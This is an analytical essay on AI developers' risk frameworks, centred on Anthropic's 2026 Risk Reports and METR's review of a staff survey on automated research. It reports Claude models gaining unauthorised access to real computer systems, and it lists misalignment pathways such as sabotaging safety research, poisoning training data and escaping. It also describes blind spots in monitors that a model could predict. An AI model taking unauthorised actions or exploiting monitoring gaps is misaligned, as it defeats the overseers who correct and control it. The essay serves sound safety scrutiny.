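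Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI 13%, and most of the others below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had chosen a tolerance. Companies could improve their governance scores considerably by adopting each other's practices, but combining the best existing practices in risk analysis would bring that score to only 28%.

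Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents rather than behaviour. A company with careful internal practices but a short policy would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises would score well. They cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, despite the company's commitment to share test results. Their criteria also give credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is far too high.

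SaferAI based the scoring criteria on its own proposal for how developers should manage risk, so a high score partly measures agreement with SaferAI. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some individual scores are debatable. Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a required refusal rate, but xAI's limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like one. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than the ranking, because anyone can check it by looking for a stated probability in the twelve documents.

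### Testing abilities or estimating total risk

Developers have a serious argument for using capability thresholds instead of probabilities of catastrophe. xAI contrasts AI with aerospace engineering because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list, and it considers detailed scenarios of losing control speculative. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets other conditions. A company can test a model on a set of hacking tasks, and another laboratory can repeat the test. The company does not need to know how many criminals would use the model, and it can strengthen safeguards before anyone has been harmed. There is no comparable test for a probability of catastrophe, and informed people's estimates can differ widely, as the forecasts of biological risk above show.

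The argument is strongest for abilities that testers can define precisely, and weaker where a threshold depends on an undefined word such as "meaningful". Eight of the twelve companies SaferAI assessed scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds. Many thresholds are therefore testable in principle, but the companies do not specify what test result would show that a model has reached them.

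The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a more fundamental objection, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, in a series that presents its authors' personal views. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies guard against the dangers they can identify as if any others were small enough to ignore. They cite Anthropic, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. In their view, Anthropic could justify the omission with a supported claim that the risk was below some percentage, but not with a lack of understanding.

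They also object to how companies interpret tests. A test shows the least a model can do, since users may later draw out abilities the testers missed and a capable model may hide what it can do. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the remaining risk it will accept, with reasons. They answer the complaint that people would attack such numbers as wrong by saying that exposing the numbers to attack is largely the purpose of publishing them. They suspect that companies avoid the exercise because honest estimates would make further development look reckless.

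Some of the texts they criticise are out of date. They judged OpenAI's 2023 framework and xAI's draft, and Google DeepMind has since added a threshold for manipulation. They found that no framework provided for estimating probabilities, but xAI now promises to estimate them. However, xAI publishes neither its estimates nor its limit, so outsiders still cannot dispute the figures.

Collman and colleagues believe that advanced AI could produce outcomes nobody can anticipate, and there are no data for estimating the probability of such outcomes. They would accept a very wide range as an honest answer. But a company could not use a range from 0.01% to 50% to decide whether to stop unless it also had a rule for acting under that much uncertainty, and a company that wanted to continue could defend a figure near the bottom.

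Their point about missed abilities is easier to act on. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Its tests would detect that ability 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, there is still about a 2.4% chance that the model has the ability. If the tests would detect it only half the time, the chance is 11%. A framework that takes a clean result as proof of absence treats both figures as zero. The developer can already partly measure the detection rate by training a model to hide a known ability and checking whether its testers find it.

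## Anthropic's Risk Reports

Collman and colleagues want every developer to publish its estimate of the total risk from its models, and Anthropic has promised something similar. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic announced on its policy page that new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". It published the first report that month and the second on August 14. Both contain many numbers, but Anthropic expresses its overall risk ratings in phrases such as "very low" and "low".

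In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to a report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. Its staff must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. They can meet all of these requirements without giving numbers, and the policy sets no limit on probability or deaths. Anthropic promised more in its announcement than the policy requires.

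### Who approves a report

Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop and release models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

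The people who decide therefore see the assessment first, as they must if it is to inform their decisions. But the timetable limits which decisions it can affect. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each model, and each report describes its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covers models up to July 15, and customers were already using all but a few internal ones. Its ratings could lead Anthropic to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but they came too late to inform the original releases. Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

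The policy requires an external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. It approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the Trust has not used this power.

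When a review does take place, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then, the executives have approved it. Outside review can still find problems, as when METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this section of the February report did not adequately support its rating.

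A separate rule covers arguments from marginal risk. It applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue because its competitors would create most of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how much the comparison influenced its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

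A company that rates the absolute risk as low does not need such an argument. In practice, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can therefore decide without the board's approval as long as they rate the risk as low. The policy does not define "high" or "low", so these two people also set the threshold between them, even though a higher rating would constrain their own decisions.

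### Which quantities the reports contain

In February, Anthropic summarised its findings on each threat with a short verbal rating. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the August ratings for weapons.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models, which Anthropic calls misalignment in high-stakes settings in August | Very low but not negligible | Low |
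| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In its February analysis of sabotage, Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 10% to 15%. It described how likely such sabotage was in words rather than numbers.

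The August report quantifies the risk from novel weapons, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the estimate in detail. Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%. If one succeeds, Anthropic estimates a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The overall estimates that Anthropic cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times the figures for one group, which would fit a world with about ten such groups.

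The upper end is equivalent to 0.2% a year. Anthropic also notes that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. A 0.2% chance of ten times the damage carries twice the expected damage of a 1% chance of the original amount. At the top of Anthropic's range, the threat it rates as "low" would therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year in expectation.

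The rating may refer only to the part of this threat that Claude models add, which would be smaller. thezvi doubts the inputs, asking how anyone can estimate the chance of success without specifying how much AI helps. He also considers 0.2% a year too low even for a world without AI.

Most of the other figures in the August report measure incidents or safeguards, such as the share of internal AI activity that automated monitors check. They could be inputs to an estimate of residual risk, but Anthropic does not combine them into one.

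### How Anthropic builds the misalignment rating

In August, Anthropic set out a formal risk model for misalignment. A computation inside an AI model counts as misaligned if it could influence the output, is not an honest mistake, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude.

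The quantity to estimate is the expected catastrophic harm from such computations that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic focuses on its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal one, and divides the harm into three parts. One part comes from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. Another comes from misalignment that arises by itself but causes harm in ways Anthropic has not listed. The third, which Anthropic calls covered risk, also arises by itself and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways:

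- doing deliberately poor work on safety research in general
- sabotaging particular safety research
- hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit
- poisoning the training data of later models
- escaping to outside computers
- running undetected inside Anthropic
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic then splits covered risk by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is known, because the company has reason to think it exists. The rest is unknown, and may be either pervasive, showing up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing in conditions so narrow that tests could miss them. For each type, the calculation is:

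risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The terms have the following ratings. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic rates the first two factors together.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
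| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Anthropic concludes from these ratings that covered risk is very low, but raises the rating to low because of uncertainty. It also rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low and considers its list of pathways sufficient.

Rating risks in words instead of numbers makes it harder to notice when a total is inconsistent with its parts. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but thezvi points out that a total cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so the total risk cannot be very low if engineered misalignment alone poses a low risk.

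### The claim that supports the others

Most of the ratings depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence for their overseers. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly on tests of complex reasoning without writing it down and on tests of hiding their actions. The absence of warning signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong if the first claim is true, but means very little if it is false. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if this one did.

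Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 5% chance that the models have covert capabilities. If they do, pervasive misalignment has a probability of 10% and safeguards fail to prevent 90% of the harm. If they don't, the figures are 0.1% and 30%. Multiplying the two factors in each case and then averaging the results, weighted by the probability of each case, gives about 0.48%. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives only 0.20%, because this ignores that the factors are high together. About 94% of the risk comes from the case where the models have covert capabilities, so the most important number in the model would be the probability of that case, which Anthropic describes only as "unlikely".

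Some of Anthropic's disclosures weaken the claim. Its overseers rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before they answer. Errors exposed this reasoning to the grading process in a share of training episodes that ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. A model whose written reasoning affects its grade may learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade. Anthropic found more of these errors after it thought it had removed almost all of them.

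Anthropic bases its rating for safeguards on the argument that a misaligned model would have to try many times to do serious damage, that monitors would see some of the attempts, and that staff would then intervene. If monitors caught each attempt 20% of the time, ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of catching at least one. But the attempts are not independent if a model can tell which activity is unmonitored. Anthropic's monitors skip some kinds of activity, and the company concedes that a model could in principle predict some of these gaps. A second filter removes false alarms before staff read about 50 cases a week. In two of its tests, this filter also discarded most of the genuine cases.

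thezvi accepts that pervasive misalignment is unlikely in current models but rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit its harm. Misalignment that had spread widely without anybody noticing would already have got past the monitors. He also thinks that ruling out eight pathways proves little about the rest, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. He would call the overall risk at least low, and is inclined towards "medium".

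### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic attributed the rise from "very low" to "low" to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own cases. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in an outside company's test environment had connected the models to the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic had not yet examined the records of that test when it published the Risk Report ten days later.

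The incidents matter to the rating mainly because they cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. None was a catastrophe, and the report does not treat cyberattacks as a separate threat. thezvi counts 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. The company discovered the break-ins only when it reviewed old runs after similar trouble at OpenAI. The monitoring described in the report covers internal use, not outside test environments, so the failure to notice the break-ins sooner doesn't directly contradict the report, but it does make a confident rating harder to defend.

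Anthropic presents the change as a response to uncertainty. The Next Web quotes a review of the draft by Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages and documents. According to the review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Their disagreement suggests that they did not regard the rating as a formality, but it does not show that either rating would have changed what Anthropic did.

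Verbal ratings also do not show changes within a rating. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader who compared only the main ratings would have seen no change between February and April, then a jump in August. The August rating was higher even though it covered fewer kinds of error. The February sabotage category included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, which the August definition of misalignment excludes.

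### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons rose after Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards. Since May 2025, the company has run automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its most capable models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. Traffic from those platforms carried a flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted a reviewer to harmful conversations.

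The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, often without checks that would have stopped even an attacker with basic skills. Anthropic thinks somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. In a separate incident, a few contractors used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological classifiers for about two weeks.

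To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and contractors asked to provoke dangerous answers had produced 378. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous conversations, because staff read only conversations it had flagged.

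Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, but it raised the rating because the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. This reasoning is sound, because Anthropic had just learned that it had underestimated how often safeguards fail. In the earlier invented example, a new model would cause 10,000 additional expected deaths a year without safeguards, and 1,000 with safeguards that block nine-tenths of the extra help it gives attackers. If one attacker in ten found a route without filters, the 1,000 would rise to 1,900, so a small gap can nearly double residual risk even if nobody has used it yet.

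Anthropic also changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", because its first report had omitted the contractor platforms. The correction suggests that Anthropic takes its assessments seriously, and it shows that the original rating was based on the safeguards Anthropic thought it had. The company had closed the gap by August, so the higher rating reflects its doubts about what else it may have missed.

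### What "low" could mean

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although all of them had agreed to the wording.

Official scales assign different probabilities to similar terms, depending on the field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while the standard for American intelligence agencies uses it for 5% to 20%. In European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". If, hypothetically, such misalignment would cause a catastrophe one time in ten without safeguards,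 and safeguards would fail three times in ten, then reading "very unlikely" as 10% gives a 0.3% probability of catastrophe, while reading it as 1 in 10,000 gives 0.0003%.

Publishing a scale would help, but readers do not always follow one. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that people took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their answers came closer to those definitions when each phrase appeared with its numerical range. *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) showed that people also assign lower numbers to the same word when the event is rarer. A reader who thinks AI catastrophes are nearly impossible will therefore take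 "low" to mean a smaller probability than a reader who expects one.

Anthropic's ratings are harder to interpret than a weather forecast because they describe risk, which includes the size of the harm. A 1% chance of a global catastrophe is a much greater risk than a 1% chance of losing a laptop. Anthropic and its reviewers have also used "low" and "very low" loosely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR (2025), in its review, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low". Anthropic's February summary described the risks as "low" for every threat, directly below a table that rated three of the four "very low". If the two phrases are interchangeable, the change in August means little.

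### Company ratings and personal estimates

In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI development goes very badly at 25%. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and one of the pilot report's two internal reviewers, has put the risk at over 10% within a decade. Both figures seem hard to reconcile with the company's rating of "low".

Much of the gap probably comes from timing. The August ratings cover models that existed on July 15, whereas Amodei and Hubinger were considering future models. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade would mean about 1% a year. If it doubled every year, the first year's risk would be about 0.01%, and half of the ten-year risk would fall in the final year. Someone who expected the risk to grow this way could rate the present risk as low and still put the chance of disaster over the decade at 10%. The personal estimates also include other developers'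 models and a wider range of bad outcomes.

But the present rating should include some of the future risk. In several of the eight pathways, a current model corrupts safety research or training data, which leads its successors to cause harm later. In February, Anthropic defined the sabotage it worried about most as sabotage that increases the probability of a catastrophe by at least half. An increase of half would raise Amodei's 25% estimate to 37.5%. If current models had a 1% chance of causing that increase, they would add 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800, to the probability of a global catastrophe. The chance of sabotage would have to be far below 1% for most people to call the added risk very low.

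The focus on present models could still explain a difference of about a thousandfold from a ten-year estimate if risk doubles every year, but only about tenfold if risk stays the same. Whether Anthropic's ratings conflict with its employees' fears depends on what number the company means by "low", which it has not given. Its policy requires it to describe how it will monitor and reduce risks in future, but not to forecast how large they will become. thezvi would like the reports to include such forecasts.

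### Reasoned reports in place of fixed thresholds

Anthropic's earlier policies listed the safeguards required for each AI Safety Level, and the first version also listed many of the tests. The company now considers such lists too rigid, because tests written in advance may miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warrants. For every threat, including biological weapons, it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

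Anthropic has also dropped its earlier commitment to keep its own risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors do, reasoning that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It keeps two narrower commitments to delay, which apply if it has a clear lead in developing a model that can automate AI research, or if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. In either case, Anthropic would delay its own models until it had a comparably strong case for their safety.

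The two published reports support part of the case for this approach. Testing a model's abilities would never have revealed that a flag had switched off the filters for 50,000 people. Anthropic found this gap in its safeguards and then had to explain what it meant for the overall risk. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed many embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet. However, Anthropic completely redacted one incident. Mythos 5, which reviewed the draft, wrote that this incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that the company could have published a less detailed account.

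Critics reply that a reasoned argument can be adjusted until it supports the decision a company wants to make. Safety frameworks were originally meant to settle in advance what a developer would do if a model reached a certain point. thezvi now expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He thinks companies should be able to relax thresholds, but only if they make a real sacrifice first, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why the rule should not apply.

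Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since May 2026, it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence would probably have led to a different conclusion under the old wording. The new wording may still describe the danger better, since Anthropic argues that a shortage of experts is the main barrier to such weapons. It is less clear that the change weakened the safeguards. thezvi criticises Anthropic for moving the threshold, but says that it also imposed "draconian classifiers on everything biological".

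Anthropic has also not said how high a rating would have to be for it to stop developing AI. In February, it concluded that continuing to develop AI passed a cost-benefit test, partly because the risks were low. By August it had raised three of its four ratings, including the one for automated research, and it reached the same conclusion. That may well be right if the risks are still small compared with the benefits, but without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the ratings influence the decision to continue.

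## Anthropic's staff survey on automated research and METR's review

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic also promised to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase, so a model should not cross the whole safety margin between two rounds of testing.

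Such a margin works only if evaluators can predict how quickly an ability grows with scale. If an ability they expected after a sixfold increase appeared after a threefold one, a model could acquire it before the next round of tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its techniques could not produce such predictions with confidence. In one field, it had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some of its tests also omitted basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so the real margin may have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

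### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic had a similar problem with automated research. It fears that AI able to do most research could advance technology fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that a model with dangerous goals could use new technology to cause unlimited harm. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its staff had not agreed on how likely this threat is, but that the potential stakes are higher than for any other threat in the report.

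In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower threshold was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher was AI that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them.

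When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described the danger as AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI abilities improve. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the second. The two can differ a lot. If researchers' work took up half the length of a project and waiting for computers the other half, doubling the researchers' speed would shorten the project by only a quarter, making progress about 1.33 times as fast.

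By then, Anthropic's tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the lower threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set, it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model was equal to an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6, a cutoff the test's designer chose by judgement. On a public set of 45 hard programming problems, the model solved 21 on average.

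The tests consisted of well-defined tasks, but researchers also have to decide what to work on, so a score above 0.6 did not show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. But in February, as in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

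### Sixteen employees

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's opinions. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better software and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure work. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

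Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which the company defined as a probability above 50%. Participants said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks and had too little knowledge of the organisation to set priorities. They credited it with "raw power" but thought it lacked taste and could not revise a plan in response to new information. They estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

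Five of the 16 respondents did not initially choose "unlikely", the answer for a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly said the chance was below 50%, so the accurate count was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

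### METR's objections

METR began its official review of this part of the Risk Report on March 6, 2026, and published the review in May. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of AI research. METR also had material from an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact METR's text or veto its publication, but did neither. In future, METR wants to allow redactions but not vetoes.

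METR graded its objections by how much they affected the report's conclusion. It had a third grade, "critical", which it did not use.

| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer covered every probability from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
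| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The wording could encourage answers that understate the model | Minor |
| Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The report left out that the improvements to software and tools would be "modest" | Minor |

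The most damaging problem is probably that the lowest answer covered too wide a range. If all 15 people had thought there was a 45% chance that a model could soon replace junior researchers, Anthropic would have reported the same result as if they had all thought there was a 1% chance. A 45% chance would be poor support for Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophe as "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

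The wording problem began with the survey's title, which named the safety level that the survey was meant to help rule in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubted that this wording had a large effect. It also had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people it contacted, although it saw only summaries of those conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who answered one way can bias a result, because some of the other 11, whom nobody asked, may have misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

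METR's objection about partial automation would apply even if every employee correctly answered "no", because research could still speed up enough to be dangerous without any model fully replacing a researcher. For example, AI might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction.

### Agreement with the conclusion

METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the rating if it had only had the report's evidence.

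Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have informed that decision. A company would also lack months of public experience with a model it uses only internally, and automated AI research would probably begin with such a model.

METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. In the updated version, it dropped its objections about the missing answer and the word "modest" because it expected Anthropic to correct both in the Risk Report. It kept its other objections and recommended that readers use the original version. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate, but they would not make the survey stronger evidence.

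### How well people judge their own speed

METR's scepticism about surveys comes partly from a randomised trial it ran in 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

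The slowdown itself is a poor guide to current tools, which are much more capable. The misjudgement is more relevant, since these people were wrong about whether the tools had sped up or slowed down work they had just finished. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of predicting what a model could do after improvements nobody had yet made.

Later self-reports from Anthropic are much higher. According to gentic.news, 130 research staff took part in a poll in March 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives more recent figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises them.

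| Model | Who answered | Self-reported output, compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff | 2 times (median) |
| Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | About 4 times (median) |
| Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | About 6 times |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | Staff in informal polls and interviews | About 12 times (average) |

METR estimates that improvement in Anthropic's models has sped up by a factor of only about two. The staff's reports could still be accurate. In the earlier example, where half of a project's time is spent waiting for computers, making researchers 12 times as fast would speed up the project by about 1.8 times. But if the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers of the February wording thought it might, these self-reports would have put Anthropic past it.

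### What a count of opinions measures

A survey of 16 employees measures staff opinion only imprecisely. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 18% of the whole staff could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger sample would narrow that range, but even thousands of employees could share the same mistake about the model.

The survey collects expert judgements about the model, which can be useful evidence. Staff who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that no test covers, and their remarks about taste and week-long projects are more informative than the count. Researchers can also check such remarks. For example, gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in research sessions with the human choice. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

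The survey was a structured judgement only to a degree. Everyone was asked the same question about the same threshold and deadline. But the experts in SaferAI's cybercrime study gave a best guess with a range, explained their reasons and could all revise their answers, while Anthropic asked people to choose between broad categories and followed up only with those on one side. If some of the five had a different threshold in mind, as Anthropic concluded, the question was not clear enough to produce consistent answers.

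The answers could be scored because the question had a three-month deadline. Opus 4.6 apparently did not become a drop-in researcher in that time, which is consistent with the final count. But this outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts well, since it favors someone who said 1% over someone who said 40% by odds of only about 1.65 to 1.

The survey influenced Anthropic's safeguards less than its wording implied. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model, so that it would not have to rely on these assessments alone. These reports cover much of what Anthropic would have had to do if a model had crossed the lower threshold, so a different count might have changed little. Doing much of that work regardless of the survey's result was a sensible way to handle an unreliable measurement.

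### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has since looked for evidence that depends less on employees' self-reports. Its *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

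The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (work done without AI) to AL5 (work AI does alone). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic classified its research work by examining Slack messages and other internal records. In August, 26% of the work was led by Claude at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

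These records describe actual work, and they far outnumber the 16 survey answers. But Anthropic used its own models to judge whether Claude led a task or helped with it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model might give too much credit to an agent that writes long, confident reports of its work, and the records may contain little about decisions that people made in person.

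The low figure for February suggests that the raters did not often mistake AL3 work for AL4. If they had, they should have found more than 1% at AL4 even then. This holds only if Anthropic rated both months in the same way and the tasks had not become harder to classify. A better check would be to compare a random sample of the ratings with the views of the people who did the work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company.

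Even a perfectly accurate index would not show whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the index measures who does the work and the threshold concerns how fast AI improves. Claude could lead most routine tasks without bringing the next model much closer, or it could lead one task that matters more than all the rest.

### Measuring the pace of progress

In February, Anthropic had already tried to track the pace of progress directly by estimating how much more computation an older model would have needed to match a newer one. It concluded with low confidence that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. In the August Risk Report, it said its models had not reached the threshold. According to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by then, and its rating for automated research was "low".

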